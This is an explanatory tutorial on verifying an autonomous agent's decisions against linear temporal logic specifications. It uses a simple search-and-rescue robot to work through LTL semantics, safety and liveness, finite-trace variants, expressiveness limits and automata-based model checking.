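# Verifying an AI agent's decisions against linear temporal logic specifications

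## What it means to verify an agent's decisions

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish whether a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers first used it on circuits, communication protocols and ordinary programs, and researchers later extended it to agents. An agent here is a system that receives information and chooses actions. Its environment is everything outside it that affects what happens, including other agents. Verifying an agent's decisions means showing that its choices meet the requirement in every situation that can arise, or finding a case in which they do not.

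A requirement has to be exact before anyone can prove anything about it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for writing exact requirements. It adds a few operators, such as "always" and "eventually", to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not", so that one formula can describe a whole sequence of events. *Introduction to Model Checking* (Katoen, 2013) lists Amir Pnueli's 1977 use of temporal logic to reason about programs in which several processes run at once as one of the field's milestones.

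Much of the work on agents concerns autonomous systems such as satellites, unmanned aircraft and driverless cars. Fisher, Dennis and Webster explain in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013) that people hand decisions to these systems when the place is remote or dangerous, the task is too long or repetitive for a person, or events move faster than a person can react. In these conditions, people may be unable to overrule a bad decision in time, so the analysis has to come beforehand.

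### A robot with three states

For example, a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors could have three states: searching (s0), survivor found (s1), and survivor reported (s2). The requirement is that the robot reports every survivor it finds. This is a much simplified version of an example in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018). In the paper, the robot moves over a grid of squares, detects a human only when they share a square, and sends a message to a second robot that lifts the rubble.

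| State | Fact true in it | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | searching | s0 (nothing found yet) or s1 (the sensors detect a survivor) |
| s1 | found | s1 (the robot puts the report off) or s2 (the robot sends the report) |
| s2 | reported | s0 (the search resumes) |

The table describes a transition system, which is a set of states, each labelled with the facts true in it, and the possible steps between them. It can be written as a tuple (S, I, R, L), where S = {s0, s1, s2} is the set of states and I = {s0} contains the state in which the robot starts. The set of possible steps is R = {(s0, s0), (s0, s1), (s1, s1), (s1, s2), (s2, s0)}. L gives each state its label, for example L(s1) = {found}. The standard definition, as in Cunha (2017), in *Model Checking*, also requires every state to have at least one next state. Runs therefore never stop, so a modeller who wants the robot to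 switch itself off adds a final state with a step back to itself.

More than one next step is possible in states s0 and s1. The environment determines the step in s0, since the robot cannot make a survivor appear, while the robot chooses it in s1. A plain transition system does not record this difference. This is often an advantage, because a check that follows every step covers whatever the environment may do and whatever the agent may choose. Dennis and colleagues therefore gave their robot's program random sensor readings, so that the checking software followed both the case in which the robot saw a human and the case in which it did not.

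A trace is one run of the system, written as an infinite sequence of states, such as s0 s0 s1 s2 s0 and so on. Baier and Katoen's textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), in a passage that *Linear-Time Behavior* quotes, uses a stricter definition, in which an execution alternates states and actions and its trace keeps only the labels of the states. Each of the rescue robot's states has a different label, so the two ways of writing a trace carry the same information. But because the trace omits actions, whoever writes the requirement can refer only to state labels. A formula can require a report only because the label "reported" marks s2. If the modeller had treated sending as an action and given s2 no label, the formula could not refer to the report.

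The model also leaves out a good deal, such as the robot finding a second survivor before it has reported the first, or the radio failing after the robot has pressed "send". These simplifications are ordinary, but they limit any result about the three states.

### Verification, testing and validation

The robot complies with its requirement if every trace it can produce satisfies that requirement. Verification determines whether all of these traces do, while testing covers only the cases that were run.

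Even in this toy example, verification covers far more runs than testing. Starting from s0, the robot has 351 different runs of ten steps and 97,229 of twenty steps, and the number keeps growing with the length, so no tester will get through them all. Model checking, the algorithmic form of verification, can still cover them because they all use the same three states and five transitions, and it searches that small graph exhaustively. A test also has to stop at some point. A robot that has sat in s1 for an hour may send its report in the next minute, so watching it for an hour cannot by itself show that it never will.

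Katoen illustrates the old maxim that testing can show the presence of errors but not their absence with a small program he gives his students. Three processes share a number x, which is meant to stay between 0 and 200. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 when x equals 200. A tester could watch the program for a long time without seeing x leave that range, but it can, because the subtracting process checks x and changes it in two separate steps. If it checks when x is 200, and the reset happens before it subtracts, x becomes −1. Programmers call this type of fault a race condition. Katoen attributes the Therac-25 accidents to one, in which a radiation machine gave at least six cancer patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

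Engineers differ in what they call "verification". NASA's *Product Verification*, part of its systems engineering guidance, counts testing as one of four verification methods, along with analysis, inspection and demonstration. Work on agents more often uses the word only for formal verification, and the contrast between verification and testing depends on that narrower sense. NASA's description of a test is consistent with this contrast, since it describes a test as yielding data "at discrete points" under controlled conditions.

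One clear advantage of testing is that it can exercise the real machine, in mud and with flat batteries. Model checking usually works on a description of the machine, and Katoen warns that it is only as good as that description. Suppose the real robot has a sixth step, from s1 straight back to s0, because a reboot wipes its memory of the find. A proof about the five-step model would still be correct, but the robot would lose survivors, which a field test might reveal.

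Validation checks whether the specification, the formula or formulas that the agent has to satisfy, is the right one. In NASA's wording, verification answers "Was the end product realized right?" and validation answers "Was the right end product realized?" Verification checks the product against the approved list of requirements, while validation checks it against a document on how people will use it, and calls for realistic conditions and typical users. A rescue robot whose sensors never detect anyone stays in s0 forever and passes verification because it has no finds to report, but it isn't the robot its buyers wanted.

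### What "rational agent" means here

Fisher, Dennis and Webster remark that an analyst of normal software cares about what it does and when, and that with autonomous software it is often vital to know why it chose to do it as well. The choices of many autonomous systems cannot be usefully explained. A neural network that steers a vehicle, for example, is an agent in the general sense, but the reasons for its actions are often opaque. The term "rational agent" refers to software that has explicit reasons for its choices and should be able to give them on request.

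Such an agent is usually built on the belief–desire–intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself, other agents and its environment, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. A BDI program keeps all three in a data store that a person or another program can read. The agent acts on them through a set of plans, each of which has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of things to do.

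In Dennis and colleagues' code for a searching robot, the robot's goal is to reach a point at which it may leave the area. While it believes that some square is unchecked, and has found nobody in its current square, it plans to move to the unchecked one. If its sensors detect a human in the same square, it adds the belief that it has found someone. That belief triggers another plan, which is to send the location to the lifting robot and record that it has done so. Anyone can trace the message to the robot's stored belief that it had found a human and its plan for that event.

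"Rational" here describes only how the software arrives at a choice, not whether the choice is good. A robot with a plan to ignore every survivor it finds on a Sunday would still count as rational, as long as its plan and its belief about the day can be inspected.

Usually only part of the system can be inspected. Engineers commonly make the decision-maker a separate component, above a controller that handles continuous quantities such as speed and pressure. In an unmanned aircraft, the agent picks the destination and the autopilot flies there; the agent steps in again only if the destination changes or something goes wrong. Software between the two has to turn measurements into facts. In an example from Dennis and colleagues' satellites, the control system uses readings such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3", while the agent uses statements such as "a thruster is broken".

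Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue for separating the agent, which makes decisions, from the controller, which handles continuous motion. An older design, the hybrid automaton, puts discrete states and the equations of continuous motion into a single model. They say this makes it hard to tell decision-making apart from control, to reuse either, and to explain why the system acted as it did. The tools for checking such models also work poorly once the decisions become complicated. With the layers separated, each can have a suitable method, and they assign formal verification to the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation to the controller, and trials in real environments to the hardware. An exhaustive check is most feasible for the agent because it rarely acts on exact sensor values and more often on whether a value has crossed a threshold, which leaves a discrete set of cases.

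Regulatory approval is another reason to verify an agent's decisions. The agent often replaces a pilot or operator, and a safety case for a crewed aircraft usually assumes that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. A BDI agent's reasoning can be inspected, unlike a pilot's, so verifiers can examine this assumption.

Verifying the agent separately from its sensors guarantees only that it decides correctly given the information it receives. Fisher, Dennis and Webster consider a robot whose sensors miss a survivor under the rubble and conclude that the system is not incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. That seems fair as a judgment of the decision-maker, but it doesn't cover the sensors, and they treat the accuracy of an agent's beliefs as a separate analysis. In the three-state model, "found" means that the sensors have registered a survivor.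 A person the sensors miss never brings the robot into s1, so the requirement that every find is reported does not cover that person.

### What the robot will do, can do and ought to do

In state s1, the robot has found a survivor but has not sent a report. We can ask whether it will report, whether it can, and whether it ought to. These questions require different logical tools, though people don't always separate them in conversation.

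Whether the robot will report depends on its traces, the possible futures that the model allows. The robot is certain to do only what it does in all of them. Plain LTL addresses this question directly, because a formula is true or false of a single trace, and the system complies when the formula is true of every trace.

"Can" has a weaker and a stronger meaning. The robot can find a survivor in the weaker sense that some trace passes through s1, though it cannot bring that about by its own choice. It can report in the stronger sense that, once in s1, it may step to s2 whenever it chooses. A single trace shows only the steps the robot took, not the alternatives it had. Katoen distinguishes temporal logics interpreted over sequences of states from those interpreted over infinite trees of states, which include the branches not taken. LTL is interpreted over sequences. It can establish possibility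 indirectly, because if the claim "the robot never reports" fails for the system, then at least one trace contains a report. But no LTL formula expresses the claim that at every moment, whatever has happened so far, a report is still possible. Plain LTL also cannot express the stronger sense of "can", which requires a strategy (a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history so far) and a way to say whose choice each step is.

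What the robot ought to do is a separate question. Suppose it stays in s1 forever. The formula for "every find is reported" is false on that trace. Most people would say that the robot ought to have reported the find and still ought to. Both statements are true even though the report never comes, so neither can mean "the robot will report". Plain LTL has no operator for "ought". Engineers who adopt a formula as the specification treat it as a standard for the robot to meet, but it is a standard only because they adopted it, and the same formula could equally serve as a forecast.

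## Stating a property in linear temporal logic

The requirement that the rescue robot report every survivor it finds is written in LTL as □(found → ◇reported). This means that at every moment, if the robot has found a survivor, it reports at that moment or later.

This way of stating requirements on programs goes back to Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Earlier work on correctness mostly concerned programs that stop, which were correct if they produced the right output for their input. Pnueli also wanted to cover programs such as operating systems, which have to keep responding to requests and don't normally stop. He argued that the main notions of correctness reduce to invariance (something holds throughout the run) and eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows). The robot's rule is an eventuality, with the same form as his example of an operating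 system that eventually grants every request. He remarked that his framework also covered programs that drive robots, although his examples all came from ordinary software.

Pnueli had previously worked with formulas that contained explicit clock times, but he came to think they were more powerful than necessary and adapted a logic of tenses instead. His 1977 paper has two basic temporal operators, G and F, which many authors now write as □ and ◇. Later authors added ○ and U.

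### Syntax and meaning

LTL formulas start from atomic propositions, which are the facts that can appear in a state's label, such as "found". The full grammar is short:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ○φ | φ U φ

A formula is an atomic proposition p, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", a formula preceded by ○ ("at the next moment"), or two formulas joined by U ("until"). Everything else is an abbreviation. For example, φ → ψ stands for ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ), ◇φ for true U φ, and □φ for ¬◇¬φ. Some authors write X, F and G for ○, ◇ and □.

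A formula is true or false at each position of a trace, with positions numbered from 0. The table follows the definitions in Tinelli's (2022) lecture slides, *Linear Temporal Logic*.

| Formula | True at position i exactly when |
|---|---|
| p | the label of the state at i contains p |
| ¬φ | φ is false at i |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at i |
| ○φ | φ is true at i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true at some position k ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i to k − 1 |
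| ◇φ | φ is true at some position k ≥ i |
| □φ | φ is true at every position k ≥ i |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

Suppose the robot finds a survivor, waits one step, reports, and then searches forever without finding anyone else. Its trace is s0 s1 s1 s2 s0 s0 s0 and so on.

| Formula | 0 (s0) | 1 (s1) | 2 (s1) | 3 (s2) | 4 and later (s0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
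| found | false | true | true | false | false |
| ○reported | false | false | true | false | false |
| ◇reported | true | true | true | true | false |
| □searching | false | false | false | false | true |
| found U reported | false | true | true | true | false |
| found → ◇reported | true | true | true | true | true |

The last row is true at every position, so the trace satisfies □(found → ◇reported). At position 3, ◇reported is true although no further report follows, because ◇ covers the present as well as the future (Pnueli had already adopted this convention). The formula found U reported is also true at position 3, although "found" is false there, because "until" doesn't require its first part to hold when its second part already does.

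"Until" in LTL also requires the second part to happen. On the trace s0 s1 s1 s1…, where the robot puts off the report forever, found U reported is false at every position. English is less strict. Someone who promises to wait until the bus comes has not broken the promise if it never does. The "weak until" operator, W, expresses this looser sense, where φ W ψ abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ □φ.

Exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true on any single trace, but a system can satisfy neither. The robot has some traces on which it finds a survivor and one on which it searches forever, so the system satisfies neither ◇found nor ¬◇found. A system that fails ◇found may therefore still have traces on which the robot finds a survivor.

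### Safety and liveness

Violations of some requirements can be traced to a definite moment, while violations of others cannot. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this distinction precise. It defines a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

A safety property says that some "bad thing" never happens. Every trace that violates the property has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. The formula □¬collision is a safety property because nothing the robot does later can undo a collision. A finite record of a run, ending with the bad event, is therefore enough to show that the run violates the property.

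A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. Formally, every finite sequence of states has some infinite continuation that satisfies the property. The formula ◇reported is a liveness property because a report could still come however long the robot has delayed. Only an infinite trace in which the robot never reports can be a counterexample.

Adding a deadline changes the type of property. "The robot reports every find within two steps" is a safety property, because if a find is still unreported after two steps, the robot has definitely failed. This matters to anyone enforcing a requirement on a running system, because they can never observe a violation if the robot only has to report eventually.

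Many properties combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider give the example of "until". φ U ψ combines the safety property that φ doesn't fail before ψ holds with the liveness property that ψ eventually holds. They prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the set of traces with no finite beginning that rules P out. S is a safety property and contains P. Let L contain the traces in P and all traces outside S, so that the only traces in both S and L are those in P. L is a liveness property because any finite sequence either has a continuation in P or has already ruled P out, and in the second case all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

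Splitting a property into safety and liveness parts is useful because the two need different proofs. For safety, a verifier typically shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. For liveness, the verifier finds a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever, such as the number of unsearched squares.

"Safety" is a technical term here and has little to do with whether anyone is safe. For example, □¬reported is also a safety property, but a robot that satisfies it never reports the people under the rubble and so leaves them there.

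### Rules that link a situation to an action

Most requirements on an agent's decisions connect a situation to a response. A few forms seem to cover a large share of them, at least for mobile robots. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) collected 245 plain-English requirements from robotics papers and derived 22 patterns from them, each with a formula to fill in. They could obtain 1,154 of 1,251 formal specifications from robotics tools and publications using these patterns. Of the 1,251 specifications, 22 were in CTL, a branching-time logic discussed below, and the rest were in LTL. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) also cites surveys in which LTL is the predominant logic for robot requirements.

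The first three rules in this table correspond to what Menghi and colleagues call instantaneous, prompt and delayed reaction.

| Rule | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| □(situation → action) | if the situation holds at position i, act at i |
| □(situation → ○action) | if the situation holds at i, act at i + 1 |
| □(situation → ◇action) | if the situation holds at i, act at i or at any later position |
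| ¬action W permission | do not act at any position before the first permission |

The formula □(situation → action) requires the action in the same state as the situation, so it suits a model in which one state can record both, such as "the light is red and the brake is on". The three-state robot has no state labelled both "found" and "reported", so any trace that includes a "found" state violates □(found → reported). This violation results from how the modeller divided up the states and isn't evidence that the robot is slow. The formula also requires the action at every position where the situation holds. In an example from Menghi and colleagues, a robot must perform an action when it reaches a location. It stays there for two steps, and in their compliant trace it performs the action at both.

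The formula □(situation → ○action) requires the action exactly one step after the situation. The trace s0 s1 s2 s0… satisfies □(found → ○reported) if the robot also reports every later find one step after it. The trace s0 s1 s1 s2… violates the formula because the robot has found someone at position 1 and has not reported at position 2. The formula □(found → (○reported ∨ ○○reported)) allows the report to come one or two steps later. LTL measures time in steps rather than seconds, and the modeller decides how long a step lasts. Pnueli deliberately did not address whether a response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds; metric temporal logic adds such durations.

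Some tools leave out ○. Dennis and colleagues use it when they explain temporal logic, but their checker's property language has only two basic temporal operators, U and R ("release"), where φ R ψ means ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). Users can define □ and ◇ from these but not ○, so they cannot write a rule about the next step.

□(situation → ◇action) is the weakest of the three reaction rules, and it doesn't require the action at any particular moment. Whatever the robot does now, it can still comply by reporting later. If it never reports, it breaks the rule, although no single choice was forbidden. A robot that finds two people and then sends one message also satisfies □(found → ◇reported), so a careful author would replace found → ◇reported with separate requirements for each person, found_a → ◇reported_a and found_b → ◇reported_b. The form is still standard. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic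 Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) lists it with □(situation → action) under "reaction" in its pattern library.

Permission rules, by contrast, restrict when the agent may act but never oblige it to. The "past avoidance" pattern of Menghi and colleagues, (¬l) U p, keeps a robot out of a location l until some condition p holds. Because U requires p to hold eventually, a robot that stays out of l forever still breaks the rule if p never comes true. If p is an operator's permission, the robot fails because the operator never gave it. The formula ¬action W permission avoids this because W doesn't require permission ever to be given.

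Even the weak version is permissive, because the first permission covers every later action. If the lifting robot must not move rubble until an engineer clears it, one clearance on Monday permits every lift for the rest of the week. To require a new clearance for each lift, we can add □(lift → ○(¬lift W clearance)), which makes the robot wait again after each lift. We can also use □(○lift → clearance), which allows a lift at the next moment only if the robot has clearance now. This formula does not cover a lift at position 0, which needs a separate condition.

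People often state permission rules in terms of the past, for example that whenever the robot lifts, someone has already cleared the lift. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) describes pure-past LTL, whose operators, such as "yesterday", refer to earlier positions in a trace. Adding past operators to LTL makes some rules shorter and easier to read, but when traces are judged from their start, it doesn't let LTL distinguish any that it couldn't before.

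### When to get the umbrella

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the temporal operators with this formula:

◇raining → ○get_umbrella

Suppose it is dry from position 0 to position 9, rains at position 10, and is dry after that. When must the agent get its umbrella?

The formula requires getting the umbrella at position 1. The operators ◇ and ○ bind more tightly than the arrow, so the formula means (◇raining) → (○get_umbrella), and we evaluate both halves at position 0. It will rain at some point after 0, so the left half is true, and the right half then requires the umbrella at the moment after 0, regardless of when the rain arrives. Dennis and colleagues also read the formula as saying that if it will be raining at some future moment, "at the next moment in time we should get our umbrella".

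A small change to the formula gives a very different rule.

| Formula | When the agent must get the umbrella, if it rains only at position 10 |
|---|---|
| ◇raining → ○get_umbrella | at 1 |
| □(raining → ○get_umbrella) | at 11 |
| □(◇raining → ○get_umbrella) | at every position from 1 to 11 |
| □(○raining → get_umbrella) | at 9 |

The formula □(raining → ○get_umbrella) is an ordinary reaction rule. Whenever it is raining, it requires the agent to get the umbrella at the next step. The original formula has no leading □, so it applies only at the start, and a second shower at position 50 creates no new requirement.

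The original formula also depends on future weather, which the agent may be unable to know. At position 0 the agent has to decide about position 1, but whether it needs the umbrella depends on the weather at position 10. Without a forecast, the agent can guarantee compliance only by getting the umbrella anyway, which the formula allows even if it never rains. The rule in the last row of the table would keep the agent dry without a wasted trip, but it also needs a one-step forecast. A designer would probably replace "raining" with something the agent can observe, such as dark clouds, or with what the agent believes about the weather, though expressing belief requires an operator that LTL lacks.

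The formula is a safety property, even though it contains ◇. It is equivalent to (□¬raining) ∨ (○get_umbrella), so a trace violates it exactly when get_umbrella is false at position 1 and raining is true at some position. Once both have occurred, no continuation of the trace can satisfy the formula. A ◇ in a formula therefore does not reliably indicate a liveness property.

### Tasks that end

Standard LTL evaluates formulas on infinite traces, so a task that ends fits only if its final state repeats forever. The alternative is LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which evaluates the same formulas on a trace with a last position. In LTLf, □ means "at every position from now to the end", and ◇ means "at some position from now to the end". *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) compares the finite and infinite versions.

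Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) suits tasks with a natural end, such as searching one building or delivering one parcel. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), which concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, uses LTLf because its training episodes end after a fixed number of steps. On a finite trace, each requirement is either met or violated when the run ends. If the robot's mission ends with a find unreported, the finite log is enough to prove that the robot violated □(found → ◇reported).

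The formula ○φ requires a next position, so it is false at the last position whatever φ is, and ¬○true is true only there. If the robot finds a survivor at the last moment of its mission, it violates □(found → ○reported), although it had no time to report. *Time to Reason* (2026) also defines a "weak next", which requires φ at the next position only if there is one. With that operator, the robot complies. The right choice of operator depends on whether the mission's owner regards an unreported last-minute find as a failure.

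Some familiar formulas have a different meaning on finite traces than on infinite ones. On an infinite trace, □◇base means that the robot returns to base again and again. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both □◇base and ◇□base mean only that the robot is at base at the last position. The pattern that Menghi and colleagues use for patrolling several locations joins one □◇ formula for each location, for example □◇kitchen ∧ □◇office. On a finite trace, this would require the robot to end up in both rooms at once. A specification written for one setting therefore needs checking before it is used in the other.

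### What LTL cannot express

LTLf cannot express every property of a single trace. No LTLf formula is true on exactly the traces of even length, and none expresses that one condition holds at every even position and another at every odd position, if both conditions may hold at once. De Giacomo and Vardi define a richer logic, linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which adds regular expressions (patterns with repetition) and can express both properties.

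A deeper limit is that an LTL formula describes one trace at a time, so it cannot express the requirement that it always remains possible to switch the agent off. Branching-time logics can express this with the operators A, meaning "on every path from here", and E, meaning "on some path from here". In computation tree logic (CTL), the requirement is AG EF off, which means that at every moment on every path, there is some path from that moment on which the agent is eventually off.

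No LTL formula is equivalent to it. The proof needs two small systems, both of which start in a state called "on", where the proposition off is false:

- System 1 can loop in "on" or step to a second state, where off is true and stays true.
- System 2 can only loop in "on".

System 1 satisfies AG EF off, because the step to the second state is always available until the agent takes it, and afterwards the agent is off. System 2 doesn't satisfy it. Suppose some LTL formula φ expressed the same requirement. Since System 1 meets the requirement, φ would be true on every trace of System 1, including the one that loops in "on" forever. That is the only trace of System 2, so System 2 would also satisfy φ, although it lacks the property. Therefore no LTL formula expresses this requirement.

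This argument relies only on the rule that a system complies when all its traces do, so adding more operators on traces to LTL wouldn't help. Removing a possible step from a system also never adds a trace, as long as every state still has a next step. An engineer could therefore even delete the off switch from a model without breaking any LTL requirement that the model satisfied before.

LTL can express some useful properties similar to the requirement. The formula □◇off is too strong, since it fails for System 1, where the agent may stay on forever. The formula □(pressed → ○off) requires the agent to be off one step after anyone presses the button, which may be closer to what an operator wants. But it is only a useful check if the model lets the operator press the button at any time. In a model where nobody ever presses it, the formula is true even if the agent has no working switch.

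De Giacomo and Vardi meet the same obstacle in planning. They can state that if an action happens, its precondition held just before, but not that the action is possible whenever its precondition holds.

CTL and LTL can each express properties that the other cannot. For example, CTL cannot express ◇□p, which requires that on every trace, p holds forever from some point on. The logic CTL* includes both. The CTL formula EF off expresses only the weaker sense of "can", in which some continuation leads to "off". Expressing the stronger sense requires a logic of strategies, such as alternating-time temporal logic (ATL).

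LTL also cannot express probabilities. Suppose two versions of the rescue robot differ only in state s1, where one sends its report with probability 0.9 at each step and the other with probability 0.1. They have the same possible traces, so they satisfy the same LTL formulas. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can distinguish them by requiring that in s1 the robot reports at the next step with probability at least 0.8. PCTL also treats endless delay differently. In both versions, the probability that the robot stays in s1 forever is zero, so once it has found someone it reports with probability 1. Yet neither version satisfies the LTL formula □(found → ◇reported), because the trace on which the robot never reports is still possible. The probabilistic result is likely to be more informative for a buyer, provided that the probabilities are right.

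Finally, LTL cannot compare one trace with another. Suppose we require a robot to be consistent, so that whenever two runs have the same sensor readings they also have the same reports. A system whose only trace has a sighting followed by a report is consistent. So is a system whose only trace has the same sighting and no report. A system that can produce both traces isn't consistent, yet it satisfies every LTL formula that the two separate systems share. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, can name several traces in one formula:

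∀π ∀π′ (□(sighting_π ↔ sighting_π′) → □(report_π ↔ report_π′))

Here π and π′ range over the system's traces, and sighting_π means that there is a sighting on trace π. The same form can express the requirement that an agent treat two people alike when they differ only in some irrelevant respect, or that its visible behaviour reveal nothing about a secret.

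## How compliance is proved or disproved

A model checker determines whether the rescue robot complies with □(found → ◇reported) by searching for a trace that violates the formula. If the robot can produce such a trace, the trace is a counterexample and the robot doesn't comply; otherwise it complies. Nobody can check the formula by evaluating it on one trace at a time, because the robot has infinitely many traces, each infinitely long.

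Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, reduced this search to a problem about automata. Their basic idea is that for any temporal formula we can build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. The check has four steps:

1. Negate the specification, so that the formula describes the violations.
2. Turn the negated formula into an automaton that accepts infinite traces.
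3. Combine the automaton with the transition system into one graph.
4. Search the graph for a cycle that can be reached from the start and contains an accepting state.

The robot checked below differs slightly from the earlier one. It never delays a report, but a reboot can wipe its memory of a find. Its possible steps are s0→s0, s0→s1, s1→s2, s1→s0 and s2→s0.

### Büchi automata

An ordinary finite automaton accepts a finite word if it finishes reading the word in an accepting state. A run on an infinite trace has no last state, so a Büchi automaton uses a different acceptance condition. Kupferman's *Automata Theory and Model Checking* defines a Büchi automaton as a tuple (Σ, Q, Q₀, δ, α). Σ is the alphabet, here the set of possible state labels. Q is a finite set of states, Q₀ contains the initial states, and α contains the accepting ones. The function δ gives the states the automaton may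 move to when it reads a given label in a given state. A run is accepting if it visits α infinitely often, and the automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace is accepting.

The negation of the robot's specification is ◇(found ∧ □¬reported), which means that at some moment the robot has found a survivor and from then on never reports. An automaton for this formula needs only two states, an initial state q0 and an accepting state q1.

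| State | Label read | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | searching | q0 |
| q0 | found | q0 or q1 |
| q0 | reported | q0 |
| q1 | searching or found | q1 |
| q1 | reported | none |

Moving to q1 is a guess that no report will follow the current find. If a report does follow, the run has no next state and ends without accepting. The automaton accepts a trace if any of these guesses is right, which happens only when the trace violates the specification.

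The guess is unavoidable because no deterministic Büchi automaton, which has exactly one run on each trace, accepts exactly the violating traces. On traces made up only of finds and reports, such an automaton would have to accept exactly those that contain only finds from some point on. Kupferman notes that no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise a condition of this type, "eventually always b".

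Tools build the automaton mechanically. In one construction that Kupferman describes, each state is a consistent choice of which subformulas are true now, and each transition must be consistent with the meaning of the operators. For example, φ U ψ is true now exactly when ψ is true now, or φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next moment. This rule alone would allow ψ to be postponed forever, so the acceptance condition requires that, infinitely often, either ψ is true or φ U ψ is false. For the robot's negated formula, the construction gives 16 candidate states, one for each combination of truth values of found, reported, ◇reported and the whole formula. Most of these states are unnecessary, and much of the later research on these translations has tried to produce smaller automata.

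Negating the specification before translating it into an automaton adds only one symbol to the formula and avoids having to complement the automaton. The alternative is to build an automaton for the specification itself and check that it accepts every trace of the robot, which requires the automaton's complement, an automaton that accepts whatever the original rejects. Vardi explains in *Alternating Automata and Program Verification* that the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and that complementing a Büchi automaton can cause a second exponential increase.

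### The robot, checked in full

The combined graph is called the product. Each of its states is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the robot and q is a state of the automaton. The product has a step from (s, q) to (s′, q′) if the robot can step from s to s′ and the automaton can move from q to q′ when it reads the label of s. A pair (s, q) is accepting if q is accepting.

This simple pairing works because the transition system has no acceptance condition, so every infinite run of the robot counts as accepting. Combining two arbitrary Büchi automata takes more care because they may visit their accepting states at different times. Kupferman gives an example of two automata that accept the same word, but whose simple product accepts no words.

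The robot has three states and the automaton two, so the product has six.

| Product state | Accepting? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| (s0, q0), the start | no | (s0, q0), (s1, q0) |
| (s1, q0) | no | (s0, q0), (s2, q0), (s0, q1), (s2, q1) |
| (s2, q0) | no | (s0, q0) |
| (s0, q1) | yes | (s0, q1), (s1, q1) |
| (s1, q1) | yes | (s0, q1), (s2, q1) |
| (s2, q1) | yes | none |

All six states are reachable. The state (s0, q1) is accepting and has a step to itself, so it forms an accepting cycle. We can reach it from (s0, q0) through (s1, q0). Dropping the automaton state from each pair gives the counterexample s0, s1, then s0 forever. In this run, the robot finds a survivor, reboots before reporting the find, and then searches forever without finding anyone else.

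Suppose an engineer fixes the memory fault, which removes the step s1→s0. The product can now move from (s1, q0) only to (s2, q0) or (s2, q1). State (s2, q1) has no next state, because the automaton cannot read "reported" in q1. The reachable product states are (s0, q0), (s1, q0), (s2, q0) and (s2, q1). Only (s2, q1) is accepting, and it lies on no cycle, so the repaired robot satisfies □(found → ◇reported).

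### Why a finite search is enough

A violating trace exists exactly when the product has a reachable accepting cycle, so searching a finite graph is enough to check infinitely many infinite traces. Kupferman's proof starts with an accepting run of the product. The run visits accepting states infinitely often, and there are only finitely many of them, so it visits at least one twice. The part of the run before the first visit is a path from the start, and the part between the two visits is a cycle. Conversely, given such a path and cycle, following the path once and then repeating the cycle forever gives an accepting run.

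If the search finds such a cycle, the path and the cycle give a counterexample of the form "prefix, then loop", which describes an infinite trace finitely. If it finds none, the system has no violating traces, because any finite system with a violating trace has one that ends in a loop. The model checker therefore doesn't need to look for irregular violating traces, such as one in which the faulty robot forgets survivor after survivor, with a longer search before each find.

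Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, give a small program that satisfies its requirement. The program picks a number x from 1 to 4 and then moves x one step at a time towards 2, and the requirement is ◇(x = 2). The automaton for the negation, □(x ≠ 2), can continue only while x differs from 2. If x starts at 4, the automaton can follow the program through 4 and 3 but cannot continue when x reaches 2. The other starting values also lead to x = 2, so there is no accepting cycle.

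They also describe "on the fly" checking, in which the tool builds the product as it searches instead of constructing it all beforehand. With the faulty robot, a search that happens to take the right path could stop at its third product state, (s0, q1), without constructing the other three. A proof of compliance must still cover every reachable product state.

Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for founding model checking. In their Turing lecture, *Model Checking: Algorithmic Verification and Debugging*, Clarke recalls that an early tool called EMC gave no counterexamples when a property failed. Michael Browne added counterexamples to another tool, MCB, in 1984. Clarke considers them invaluable for debugging and says some people use model checking only to get them.

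Counterexamples are also easy to confirm. Anyone can compare the steps s0→s1, s1→s0 and s0→s0 with the robot's list and see that no report follows the find. The answer "holds" is harder to confirm, because the tool must have translated the formula correctly and searched everywhere. Partly for this reason, researchers have used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify one of the translations from LTL to Büchi automata.

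### What the check costs

Vardi gives the running time as O(|P| · 2^O(|φ|)), where |P| is the size of the system and |φ| is the length of the formula. The time grows linearly with the size of the system and exponentially with the length of the formula. The exponential factor comes from translating the formula, since searching the product takes time proportional to its size.

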